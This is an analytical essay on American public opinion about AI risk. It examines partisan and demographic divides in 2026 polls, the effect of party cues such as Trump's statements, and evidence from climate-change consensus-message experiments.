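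The gap is widest on the environment, which has divided the parties for decades. People may be bringing an old disagreement to a new technology, much as participants did in Kahan's Zika experiment. The gap may also have a simpler explanation. Data centres use a lot of electricity and water, so anyone who already cares about pollution has a good reason to count that against AI, regardless of what their friends would say.

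Attitudes to data centres show that not every dispute becomes more partisan. Between the spring and summer waves, opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. This was the largest change in the survey, and it slightly narrowed the gap between the parties.

### Party compared with age, sex and use of AI

Party is not an especially good predictor of pessimism about AI. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, pessimism differed by party about as much as by sex, and less than by age or ethnicity.

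| Groups compared | Expecting a negative impact on society | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 43% and 37% | 6 |
| Women and men | 43% and 36% | 7 |
| Middle and upper incomes | 42% and 33% | 9 |
| Under 30 and 65 or over | 48% and 35% | 13 |
| White and Asian adults | 43% and 24% | 19 |

This comparison slightly understates the importance of party relative to age and income. The age and income rows compare only the most and least pessimistic groups and omit everyone in between, while the party row includes nearly the whole sample. Age would look less important if the table compared everyone under 50 with everyone older.

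Age gaps depend on the question at least as much as partisan gaps do. Young adults are clearly the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. But in a June 2026 Pew survey, 55% of adults under 30 and 59% of those aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, and Pew described the two groups as on par. In 2021, the share had been 12 points higher in the older group. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 81% of millennials and 82% of baby boomers were very or somewhat concerned about AI.

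Polls differ on which age group is more worried about the speed of AI. Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, while Fox News found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say AI use was moving too fast. Gottfried and colleagues found almost no difference, with 61% to 65% of each age group saying AI was advancing too quickly. Differences in the questions and samples may partly explain these results, since Fox asked registered voters about the use of AI, while the other two asked all adults about its development.

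In the Annenberg survey, the widest division was between people who use AI and people who don't. Of those who had not used it in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already dislike it may avoid using it.

Differences in AI use can't explain the age gap, however. Young adults use AI more than older people do, which would tend to make them less pessimistic. If each age group's views depended only on how much its members used AI, about 38% of under-30s and 42% of those aged 65 or over would have expected a negative impact. The actual figures were 47% and 30%. Something other than use must be making young people pessimistic, and fear for their jobs is an obvious candidate. According to Pew, the share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose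 from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

AI use doesn't explain much of the difference between the parties either. About a third of both Democrats and Republicans in the Annenberg survey were heavy users. Use varies more by ideology. In a March survey, YouGov (2026) found that very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% to 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% to 28%). Liberals who have tried AI only a few times may have formed a worse impression of it than conservatives who use it regularly.

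Education seems to matter less than its role in other disputes about science might suggest. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that majorities at every level of education doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. In the April Fox News poll, women without a college degree were among the most pessimistic groups, with 60% viewing AI unfavourably, but that was almost the same as the share of Democrats (61%) and below that of independents (64%).

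Characteristics like these predict very little, even together. In the Clearer Thinking study, a statistical model explained only 8% of the variation in people's concern. Only being a woman and being spiritual had more than a negligible effect, and both effects were very modest. Two Democrats of the same age and sex are likely to disagree about AI nearly as much as two Americans picked at random.

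### Cultural values

Party and ideology could both be poor measures of what divides people on AI risk. On Kahan's account, the values behind them should predict views of AI risk better. Egalitarian communitarians should be the most likely to see AI as dangerous, and hierarchical individualists should be the most doubtful.

Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 to test how values influence attitudes to AI. They asked whether people supported using and governing AI in several applications. Individualism, egalitarianism, a general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology all helped predict the answers. People who believed an application would be beneficial were more likely to support using it, but this belief made little difference to their views on how to govern it.

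The survey gives cultural cognition some support, since two of the four influences are the values that Kahan measures, but the other two are not cultural in his sense. A cautious person may dislike AI, motorcycles and surgery because they all seem risky, even if no group they belong to has a position on them. The survey also predates ChatGPT, when few Americans had used a chatbot and mainly specialists worried about extinction from AI. People's views on using AI in a particular job may have little to do with their views on whether it could cause human extinction.

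A link between values and attitudes does not show that people are protecting their standing in a group, since different starting beliefs about companies and regulators could produce the same link.

The American pattern may not hold abroad, where parties and values combine differently. Individualism relates to worry about the environment differently in Arkansas than in Seoul. If the same is true of worry about AI, governments elsewhere could not use American polls to predict which of their citizens would distrust a warning about AI.

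## How party leaders can turn AI risk into a partisan question

Within two weeks of President Trump calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax, two polls in September 2026 found wider partisan gaps over AI than earlier polls had. Political scientists call a statement like Trump's a party cue, a signal from a party's leaders about which position its supporters should take. Such cues have helped divide Americans over climate change, and Trump's may have done the same for AI, but the timing of the polls alone can't show that it did.

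### How a cue reaches a voter

Several things have to happen before a cue from party leaders changes anyone's mind. The leaders take a position, and it helps if the other party's leaders reject it, because voters can't tell which side is theirs from a position that everybody shares. Journalists report the disagreement. Supporters see the reports and remember who said what, and some then change their own views to match their leaders'.

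Most of a party's supporters either don't hear about a leader's statement or don't change their poll answers because of it. If half hear about it and one in ten of those change their answer, the party's figure moves by only five percentage points.

News coverage can also have effects that no politician intended. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) argues that people who see stories about a bitterly divided public react by moderating their own positions, but also come to dislike the other party more. If AI follows this pattern, coverage of a partisan fight over AI could bring voters closer together on regulation while making them less willing to listen to an expert they associate with the other side.

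A leader's cue can change what supporters think of the experts as well as the issue. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reports that Trump asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. The question can lead people to look for a selfish motive, such as a wish to burden smaller competitors.

Walter's estimate that most AI experts see a serious risk of extinction rose from 20% to 43% when he gave the pioneers' endorsements a likelihood ratio of 3. If Trump has persuaded him that company leaders would warn of extinction whether or not most experts were worried, Walter might give their warnings a ratio of only 1.2, which would raise his estimate from 20% to 23%. Trump would have kept Walter's estimate low without mentioning how many experts are worried.

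### Experiments on party cues

The best-known experiment on this subject is *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, by James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus (2013). Participants read about oil drilling or the DREAM Act, a proposal to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children. The researchers varied the strength of the arguments for and against, and whether they told participants that the parties were far apart.

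Participants tended to side with the stronger argument when the experiment presented the parties as not far apart. When it presented them as polarised, participants followed their party even if it had the weaker argument, and felt more confident in the opinions they formed. According to the summary in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026), participants rated arguments in line with their party's position only when the parties were presented as polarised.

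This implies that a good argument about extinction risk from AI could persuade people in both parties now and later stop persuading people in one of them, even though the argument hadn't changed. The experiment didn't measure opinions of experts, but someone who finds an argument weak because of the party behind it will probably think less of whoever makes it.

Cues can also target the science directly. Pate and colleagues describe another experiment, on fracking and carbon nanotubes, in which politicised information about the science reduced support for the technologies. Few Americans probably had a partisan view of carbon nanotubes beforehand, so this kind of message can reduce support even for a technology with no long political history.

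But people don't always follow their party. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook tested reactions to a 2007 energy law. Participants who expected to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to justify their opinion of the law did not. Support for the law from some members of both parties also affected how much people reasoned as partisans. This matters for AI because Republican politicians disagree with one another about it.

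In one large experiment, political statements about AI brought people's views closer together. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, attributed to a fictitious politician. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. People reacted more to the statement that opposed their initial view of the technology.

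Battiston and colleagues suggest that politicising AI may therefore reduce polarisation, but that seems too hopeful, because their participants read what a politician might say about AI and didn't hear it from a leader they already loved or hated. In the Druckman experiment, knowing that the parties were far apart made people stop following the better argument. Together, the two results suggest that Americans would divide more readily over who is speaking about AI than over what that person says.

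Most participants in the AI experiment also knew little about the technology. Only 24% correctly identified prediction as how language models work. If people rely on their party when they know little about an issue, party cues about AI may be unusually powerful.

### The precedent of climate change

In Gallup's polls of the late 1990s, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun. By 2008 they were more than 30 points apart, even though the scientific evidence had become stronger.

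Republican voters may have come to doubt climate science at least as much by reacting against Democratic leaders' messages as by following their own party's. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula reached this conclusion in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) by comparing trends in news coverage with trends in opinion. Democratic leaders appeared more prominently and consistently in the coverage than Republican sceptics did, and Republican voters became more sceptical after messages from Democrats. An experiment also supported the conclusion. The order of events in the news can't prove it, because Democratic politicians may have spoken up when something else was also turning Republicans against climate policy.

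If the same thing happens with AI, Trump's opinion may not be decisive. Republicans could become sceptical because the politicians they hear warning about AI are mostly Democrats, and Democrats could become more worried because Trump says there is nothing to worry about. Concern about extinction rose almost entirely among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but most of that period came before Trump's statements in September.

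According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), Trump explicitly compared fears of AI taking control to warnings about climate change. Kahan's team made a similar link with the Zika virus. A Republican who has never thought about AI safety but has long distrusted climate scientists can now extend that distrust to the people warning about AI.

The comparison with climate change has limits. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found much less political division over AI scientists than over climate scientists, at least until early 2025. The most visible warnings about AI come from company executives, some of them popular with Republicans, whereas the best-known campaigner on climate change was Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president. Because AI experts disagree about the risk of extinction, a politician who doubts it can cite some of them instead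 of attacking the whole field.

### What makes a new issue partisan

American states passed some of their first AI laws with support from both parties. To find out why, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (*How New Issues Become Polarized*) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four legislative debates. They identify four possible triggers of partisan conflict: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who joins the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

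The way supporters define a problem can affect whether a bill wins broad support, as in Idaho in 2019. The legislature was considering a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied that this was a real problem. The Republican sponsor then dropped a requirement to show that the software was free from bias and focused on transparency, saying that people should at least be able to see inside the "black box". The bill passed unanimously.

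Party support for AI rules can depend heavily on the policy tool, as a case in Illinois shows. Legislators from both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. In the survey, 67% of Democratic legislators preferred formal regulation of AI, compared with 38% of Republicans.

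The choice of witnesses may have influenced how Colorado's legislators voted. No academics testified on a 2021 bill about insurers' use of AI. Insurance and business groups opposed it, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and it attracted more Republican votes. But the bills also differed in other ways. The police chiefs' association favoured a pause on buying facial recognition, and division among the technology's users would have made it easier for Republicans to vote yes even without the academics' support.

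In the survey, legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did and academics slightly lower. But when the question was about ethical and social issues, academics came second on average in both parties. Republican legislators seem to have thought academics more worth hearing on some subjects than others, rather than dismissing them altogether.

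The fourth trigger is easiest to see in how legislators judged particular uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Democrats saying risks outweigh benefits | Republicans saying so | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Policing | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Replacing labour | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% | −3 |

The parties were far apart on the police and the military, where they already disagreed, and close on recommendation systems and driverless cars. Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, so these gaps have a margin of error of roughly 17 points. The top two rows are therefore solid evidence that the parties differ, but the bottom two are weak evidence that they agree. Only about 2% of the legislators the researchers contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

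None of the four debates was about extinction, but the framework suggests that the parties could agree about the risk for years and still fight over what to do about it. Neither party has a traditional position on machines escaping human control, whereas the usual remedy, government regulation of private companies, is one of their oldest disagreements.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI on most questions, but Democrats were more supportive of regulation.

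Between the two surveys, support for regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. The two increases were not statistically significantly different, so the narrowing could be due to chance. The overall rise in support is much clearer, and it came after ChatGPT's release, when Republican officials could see the technology for themselves and their national leaders had said little about it.

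### Divisions that came before Trump's statements

Some voters had divided by party over AI before leaders gave them much guidance. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, since accepted by *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whether AI would replace workers or help them, and how it would affect wages, hiring and consumers. They then used a statistical method, latent class analysis, to group people who gave similar patterns of answers.

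*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes the four resulting groups. Complementers expect AI to help workers, substituters expect it to replace them, sceptics doubt that it will have the promised effects, and the uncertain don't know. Substituters were more likely to favour heavy AI regulation, automation taxes and immigration restrictions, so their preferences don't fit neatly with either American party. Even so, the team found that beliefs about AI already divided voters along partisan lines, and concluded that politicians could easily exploit this.

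YouGov ran that survey in November 2023, almost three years before Trump's "hoax" posts. Voters' beliefs may therefore have shaped what politicians found it useful to say, as well as being shaped by it. The study was about economic harm, and someone who expects to lose a job to AI may have no opinion about extinction.

Support for the technology began to divide the parties about a year later. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) is a survey in which 11 Americans every day rate how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026 it had 8,551 respondents. Republicans have been more supportive than Democrats since December 2024, the month after Trump won the presidency. Overall average support fell over the two years from about 1.0 to 0.5 on a scale from −3 to 3.

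Jones suggests that people may like a powerful new technology better when their own party controls the government. An election result could therefore shift opinion without any cue about AI. Jones also considers that Elon Musk's growing association with AI may have worried Democrats, or that the technology's commercial success may have appealed to Republicans. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

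Opinions of the companies have also split by party. In the Axios Harris reputation poll published in May 2026, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap was just one point, and the company ranked 15th for overall reputation among 100 well-known companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

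Anthropic had angered the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This may be why it did not gain the Republican goodwill that other AI companies did. If so, the dispute served as a cue about a particular group of experts. But the poll measured companies' reputations, and customers can admire a company without believing its scientists. Axios also points out that younger voters lean left and worry more about entry-level jobs, so some of the apparent effect of party could be due to age.

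### What Trump has said about AI risk

Trump's public position on AI changed several times in 2026. In the spring, he told Fox News that there should be some safeguards on advanced AI, and White House officials said he was considering government tests of powerful systems before their release.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Duster (2026) reports in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* that on 13 September Trump spoke against a slowdown but was not opposed to some guardrails.

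A day later, on 14 September, Trump took a much harsher position in a series of posts, calling the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) reports that he described efforts to limit the technology as a conspiracy and said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

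On 29 September, Trump announced an agreement with leaders of AI companies that included internal and external reviews of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails". Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) treats the remark as a sign of openness. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

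Some of these statements are easier to reconcile than they look. Someone can dismiss the idea of a robot takeover and still accept rules against fraud or hacking, and "guardrails" can mean something much weaker than "robust regulation". But on 14 September Trump rejected both the danger and the need for new guardrails. Republicans who want to agree with the president can adopt his clear and memorable position on extinction, but they would have to choose among his statements on policy, which have varied from week to week.

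### Why a single poll can't show that a cue worked

There seem to be no published polls in which Democrats and Republicans answered the same question about AI risk both shortly before and shortly after 14 September, or shortly before and after the November statements. The September polls by YouGov and AP-NORC both began after the "hoax" posts.

A single poll taken after a president's statement can't show whether the statement changed opinion. Suppose the poll finds that 75% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans are worried about AI. If both figures were 75% the week before, Republicans have become less worried, perhaps because of the president. If both were 55%, Democrats have become more worried and Republicans haven't changed. If they were already 75% and 55%, neither figure changed after the statement.

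A second poll from before the statement would help, but ordinary polls are too small to detect modest effects. If each poll included 500 Republicans, and weighting reduced precision as much as it did in the Annenberg survey, the margin of error for a change in the Republican figure would be about eight points, so a five-point shift caused by the statement could easily go unnoticed.

Jones plans to continue the daily survey until at least June 2027, so its data should cover the whole autumn. But only about 330 people take it each month. If a third of them are Republicans and their answers have a standard deviation of 1.7, a month-to-month change in the Republican average would have to exceed about 0.45 points on the seven-point scale to be distinguishable from chance. That is almost as large as the total drop in average support over two years.

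Even two large, well-timed polls would leave the cause uncertain, because so much else happened that September. Researchers often handle this by comparing one group with another. If the same news reached everyone, any extra change among Republicans might be due to Trump. But this doesn't work if Democrats react to Trump by moving the other way, as the climate research would lead us to expect, because the extra change would then combine Republican loyalty with Democratic backlash.

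Party membership can also change. If some worried Republicans grew tired of the president and started calling themselves independents, the average Republican would appear less worried about AI even though nobody had changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this by interviewing the same people repeatedly and grouping them by the party they named in the first interview.

### Republicans who want regulation

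Republican voters worried about AI companies without prompting from party leaders. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, published a poll of 750 Republican voters. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems. Another 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards.

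The poll also asked respondents to choose between two members of Trump's circle. Only 12% sided with David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who wanted to "let the private sector cook", while 71% sided with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who promised to keep things safe. Few people will oppose safety when a pollster words the choice that way, so the result probably exaggerates how firmly Republicans reject Sacks's view. But it does show that a Republican who wanted regulation could find a senior Republican to agree with.

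Several of ARI's questions mentioned Trump, so the questions themselves were party cues. When the poll described federal testing as a plan Trump was considering, 77% supported it. In a question that didn't mention Trump, 85% supported independent audits. The two proposals differ, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of his name, but Republicans evidently didn't need to hear it to support oversight.

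The accord of 29 September put Trump at odds with these voters. In May, 82% of them had agreed that big technology companies developing powerful AI "should not be allowed to police themselves". Repeating the poll could show whether they still thought so after Trump endorsed self-policing. The "hoax" posts at least did not cause a general shift in opinion, since most Republicans still told AP-NORC later that month that AI was developing too fast.

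Republican politicians disagree among themselves too. Salon's *Hoax* (2026) contrasted Trump's remarks with calls for regulation from both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and that September the Republican senator Josh Hawley joined a Democrat in proposing mandatory government evaluation of advanced AI systems. Some of these politicians may care more about children's safety or states' rights than about extinction. But as long as prominent Republicans take both sides, their voters receive mixed cues, which doesn't fully match the Druckman experiment, where the parties took clearly different positions.

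### Testing the effect directly

Wang (2026) registered a closely related experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, in August 2026. Wang planned to recruit 600 to 800 people and ask what they expected from AI. Some would then reflect on an economic group they belonged to, others on a cultural group, and the rest on neither. Everyone would then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social consequences of AI, and answer questions about policy. The registered end date was 1 November, and no results have appeared.

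The design tests whether thinking about one identity or another changes people's priorities, not whether they follow a party leader. It can also detect only fairly large differences between the two identities' effects, of about half a standard deviation or more. A null result would therefore not rule out effects as small as those of most political messages.

Trump's changes of position would allow a more direct test. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope ran a similar test on other issues, using policies on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions at different times. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told Trump had taken. For AI, researchers could randomly show Republicans and Democrats the "hoax" post, the November remark about guardrails, or neither, and then ask what share of AI experts see a serious risk of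 extinction. Both quotations are genuine, so researchers would not need to invent any. If Republicans who read the "hoax" post gave lower estimates than those who read neither statement, it would be the first direct evidence that a party leader can change what people think AI experts believe.

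## What happens when people are told what experts agree on

If a president's posts can lower people's estimates of how many experts are worried, telling people an accurate figure might raise those estimates again. Researchers call a statement that gives such a figure a consensus message. Most experiments on these messages concern climate change, where the usual message is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening.

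### The chain from message to policy

According to the gateway belief model, people who read that sentence should first raise their estimates of how many scientists agree, then become more convinced of warming and more worried about it, and finally become more supportive of action. *The Gateway Belief Model* quotes the American political strategist Frank Luntz, who made a similar prediction in 2002. He expected public views on global warming to change if people came to think the science was settled, and advised clients to keep stressing the lack of certainty.

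Researchers measure each step by asking the same questions before and after the message. For perceived consensus, people estimate the percentage of climate scientists who have reached the conclusion. For the later steps, they rate how sure they are that warming is happening, how much of it humans cause, how worried they are, and whether people should be doing more or less about it. The last question isn't about a particular tax or law, so answering "more" is easier than supporting a real policy.

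The model predicts that the effect will shrink at each step, because the message is about scientists and contains nothing about worry or policy.

### The first experiment and Kahan's objections

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested the 97% message on 1,104 Americans. Most participants read one of ten versions of the message, while a control group read unrelated news stories. Estimates of how many scientists agree rose by 12.8 percentage points more among those who read the message than in the control group. Republicans responded more strongly than Democrats.

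The paper concluded that this change led to greater support for action, but its own figures imply a very small increase. On scales from 0 to 100, each extra point of perceived consensus went with 0.12 points more belief in climate change, 0.15 points more belief in human causes and 0.07 points more worry. Each point of worry in turn went with 0.19 points more support. Multiplying the figures along every route from perceived consensus to support, and adding up the results, gives about 0.04. The predicted effect of the message on support is therefore

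12.8 × 0.04 ≈ 0.5 points out of 100.

In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), Kahan reanalysed the data and argued that they didn't support even this. The original paper reported before-and-after averages for belief, worry and support that combined people who saw the message with people who didn't. When Kahan separated the two groups, support had risen by only 2.1 points more in the message group, a difference that chance would produce about one time in nine. The difference in belief that climate change is happening was also too small to distinguish from chance. Worry and belief in human causes rose detectably, but the message explained less than 1% of the variation in either.

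Kahan also objected that the statistical model estimated the message's effect only on perceived consensus. The remaining links in the model were correlations across the whole sample, including people who had read about a *Star Wars* cartoon instead of the message. Republicans' estimates of scientific agreement rose more than Democrats' did, but their beliefs, worry and support did not rise more.

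In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017) replied that a message can affect support indirectly even when the overall effect is too small to detect. They found that adding direct links from the message to the other variables made no difference once the model included perceived consensus. They also pointed out that small differences were hard to detect because the control group had only 115 people, compared with 989 who saw a message.

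The reply also quoted Kahan's own earlier work. In 2003, critics objected that cultural worldviews explained only 1.6% of the variation in attitudes to gun control. Braman and Kahan answered that even modest differences between individuals can matter a great deal in politics. Van der Linden's team thought the same argument applied to consensus messages.

### The replication, and which points survive

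The most useful part of the reply was a new experiment with 6,301 Americans, later published in full as *The Gateway Belief Model*. This time the two groups were almost exactly the same size.

| What researchers measured | Change with the message | Change without it | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus (0–100%) | +16.8 | +0.6 | 0.88 |
| Warming is happening (1–7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.14 |
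| Humans are causing it (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.23 |
| Worry (1–7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.11 |
| Support for action (1–7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the groups divided by how much individuals typically vary. If the changes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the message will have a larger increase in perceived consensus than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 73% of the time. For support for action, the figure is about 52.5%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

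The replication shows that the effect on support is probably real. Kahan, who knew of the replication when writing the 2017 critique, objected that a huge sample can make a trivial effect statistically significant. But a larger sample only measures an effect more precisely. The effect was also fairly similar in size in the two experiments. The extra 0.08 points of support in the replication is about 1.3% of the scale's range, compared with 2.1% in the original data. Kahan was therefore right that the message did little to increase support, though the original experiment was too small to show whether it had any effect.

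Kahan's objection to the causal chain also still holds. Researchers randomly assigned the message, so they can say that it changed both worry and support. But they can't say that the extra worry produced the extra support, because they did not randomly assign worry. Both might have risen because some participants wanted to please the researchers. *The Gateway Belief Model* accepts that proving the order would require separate experiments that change the middle steps on their own.

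A simpler doubt about the large first step is that people who have just read "97%" may only be repeating it when asked for a percentage. Nearly a third of those who saw the message in the 2015 experiment answered exactly 97%. Van der Linden's team cites an experiment in which an unrelated high number had no such effect, but people could still have remembered the right number without believing it. The small changes in belief suggest that at least some people took the message seriously.

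### Did the message bring the parties together?

Van der Linden's team expected that if Kahan's work on cultural cognition was right, a consensus message would drive liberals and conservatives further apart. In the replication, both sides instead raised their estimates of scientific agreement, and conservatives raised theirs more.

Conservatives could have gained more than liberals without being more receptive, because they started further from 97%. On average, they started at 62% and liberals at 76%. If each group had moved half of the way to 97%, conservatives would have gained 17.5 points and liberals 10.5. The gap between them would have halved, from 14 points to 7, even though both groups gave the message the same weight.

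The replication found no reliable party difference in how much the message changed people's own beliefs about the climate, their worry or their support for action. But the experiment was too small to show that the message worked equally well for both parties. It included 1,491 Republicans and 2,076 Democrats, with each party split between the message and control groups, so the margin of error on a party difference in the effect is about 0.13 standard deviations. That is larger than the whole effect on support (0.09). Even if the message had no effect on Republicans' support, the researchers would probably not have detected a difference between the parties.

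Some other experiments have found that consensus messages backfire. Kahan cites one by Cook and Lewandowsky in which Americans with strong free-market views reacted against the message, and another by Bolsen and Druckman that found a similar reaction among politically sophisticated Republicans. Van der Linden's team replies that Cook and Lewandowsky, working with Ecker, did not replicate the reaction in a larger American sample. In a review of the research, Landrum and Slater call the influence of consensus messages on public opinion "hotly debated". Backfires seem to be rare, so the debate is now mostly about whether the benefits are large enough to matter.

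The effects may also fade. Kahan describes an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which a consensus message made people more likely to believe in human-caused climate change. Six months later, their beliefs were no longer detectably different from before the message.

### The test in 27 countries

Until recently, almost all of this evidence came from the United States and a few other rich countries. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people on six continents. As in earlier studies, the 97% message had a substantial effect on perceived consensus (*d* = 0.47) and much smaller effects on belief that climate change is real (0.06), belief in human causes (0.10) and worry (0.05). There was weak evidence against any direct effect on support for public action (0.02).

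The participants were not representative of their countries, and 68% had university degrees. They underestimated the scientific consensus by only 12 points on average, so people who know less about the consensus might respond more to being told about it.

People on the right, and people who distrusted climate scientists, corrected their estimates more than others did, but as in the American replication, they had started with lower estimates. Većkalov and colleagues found that among people who began with the same estimate, those on the left tended to move further. So politics may still have affected how much weight people gave the message, and the difference in starting points may have hidden that effect. This fits both explanations in the earlier example of Ruth and Walter, since a right-leaning person may have had a reason to resist the figure or may just have trusted its source less.

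A third of the participants saw a longer message, which added that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis. It didn't increase worry, support for action or belief that there is a crisis any more than the standard message did, possibly because participants already knew roughly how many experts thought this. Their average estimate was only four percentage points too low. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to persuade people. If they are right, consensus messages about AI may not persuade people either, because experts agree even less on most AI questions.

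### What agreement makes people think of the scientists

When 97% of a profession agrees, the evidence may be so strong that competent people can hardly disagree, or the profession may be punishing dissent. *Learning from and about scientists*, by Reed Orchinik and colleagues, tested how people who hear such a figure decide which explanation is more likely.

In one study, 2,545 Americans imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, participants rated how likely the claim was to be true. They also rated the skill and bias of the scientists who agreed and of those who didn't.

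Among the 847 people who received no other information, each additional percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale, so going from an even split to 99% agreement raised it by about 12 points. On average, agreement also made people think the scientists in the majority were more skilled (by 0.15 points per percentage point of agreement) and more biased (by 0.11 points).

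People's opinions of the scientists helped determine whether they were persuaded. Those who came to see the majority of scientists as more skilled tended to become more convinced about the climate, while those who came to see them as less skilled tended to become less convinced. These judgements predicted changes in belief better than party, age, education and similar characteristics did. Republicans and Democrats started with very different opinions of the scientists but generally changed them in similar ways.

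For about a quarter of participants (26%), more expert agreement reduced belief on average. The study also reports that 54% of people became less convinced when agreement rose from 97% to 99%, but most of that could be noise rather than suspicion of near-unanimity. People rarely give exactly the same answer twice on a 100-point scale, so nearly half might have given a lower number the second time even if the small increase in agreement had no effect on them.

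Background information improved the scientists' reputation a little. Some participants first read a paragraph about the long history of climate science, which made the scientists in the majority seem more skilled and raised belief in human-caused climate change by about 2.4 points at any given level of agreement among scientists. Another paragraph, about how scientific institutions guard against bias, had little effect on how biased people thought the scientists were.

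People can come to believe that more experts agree without changing their own view of the issue. For example, someone may accept that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but think they agree because they all want funding.

Opponents can also dispute the consensus figure. *The Gateway Belief Model* cites experiments in which consensus messages became less persuasive when someone contested them. PsyPost's *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* reports that even brief exposure to climate misinformation can lower perceived consensus, and that people then tend to worry less and support action less.

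### What has been tried with AI

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tells people how many experts see a serious risk from AI and reports the effect by party. The consensus-message experiments on AI described earlier were about its benefits.

The closest experiment on risk used stories instead of figures. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) compared accounts of AI as a future threat to humanity with accounts of the problems it causes now. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that more than 10,000 people took part and that the catastrophe stories raised concern. But people can become more worried after reading a frightening story without learning how many experts believe it.

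*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is closer to the before-and-after design of the climate studies. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

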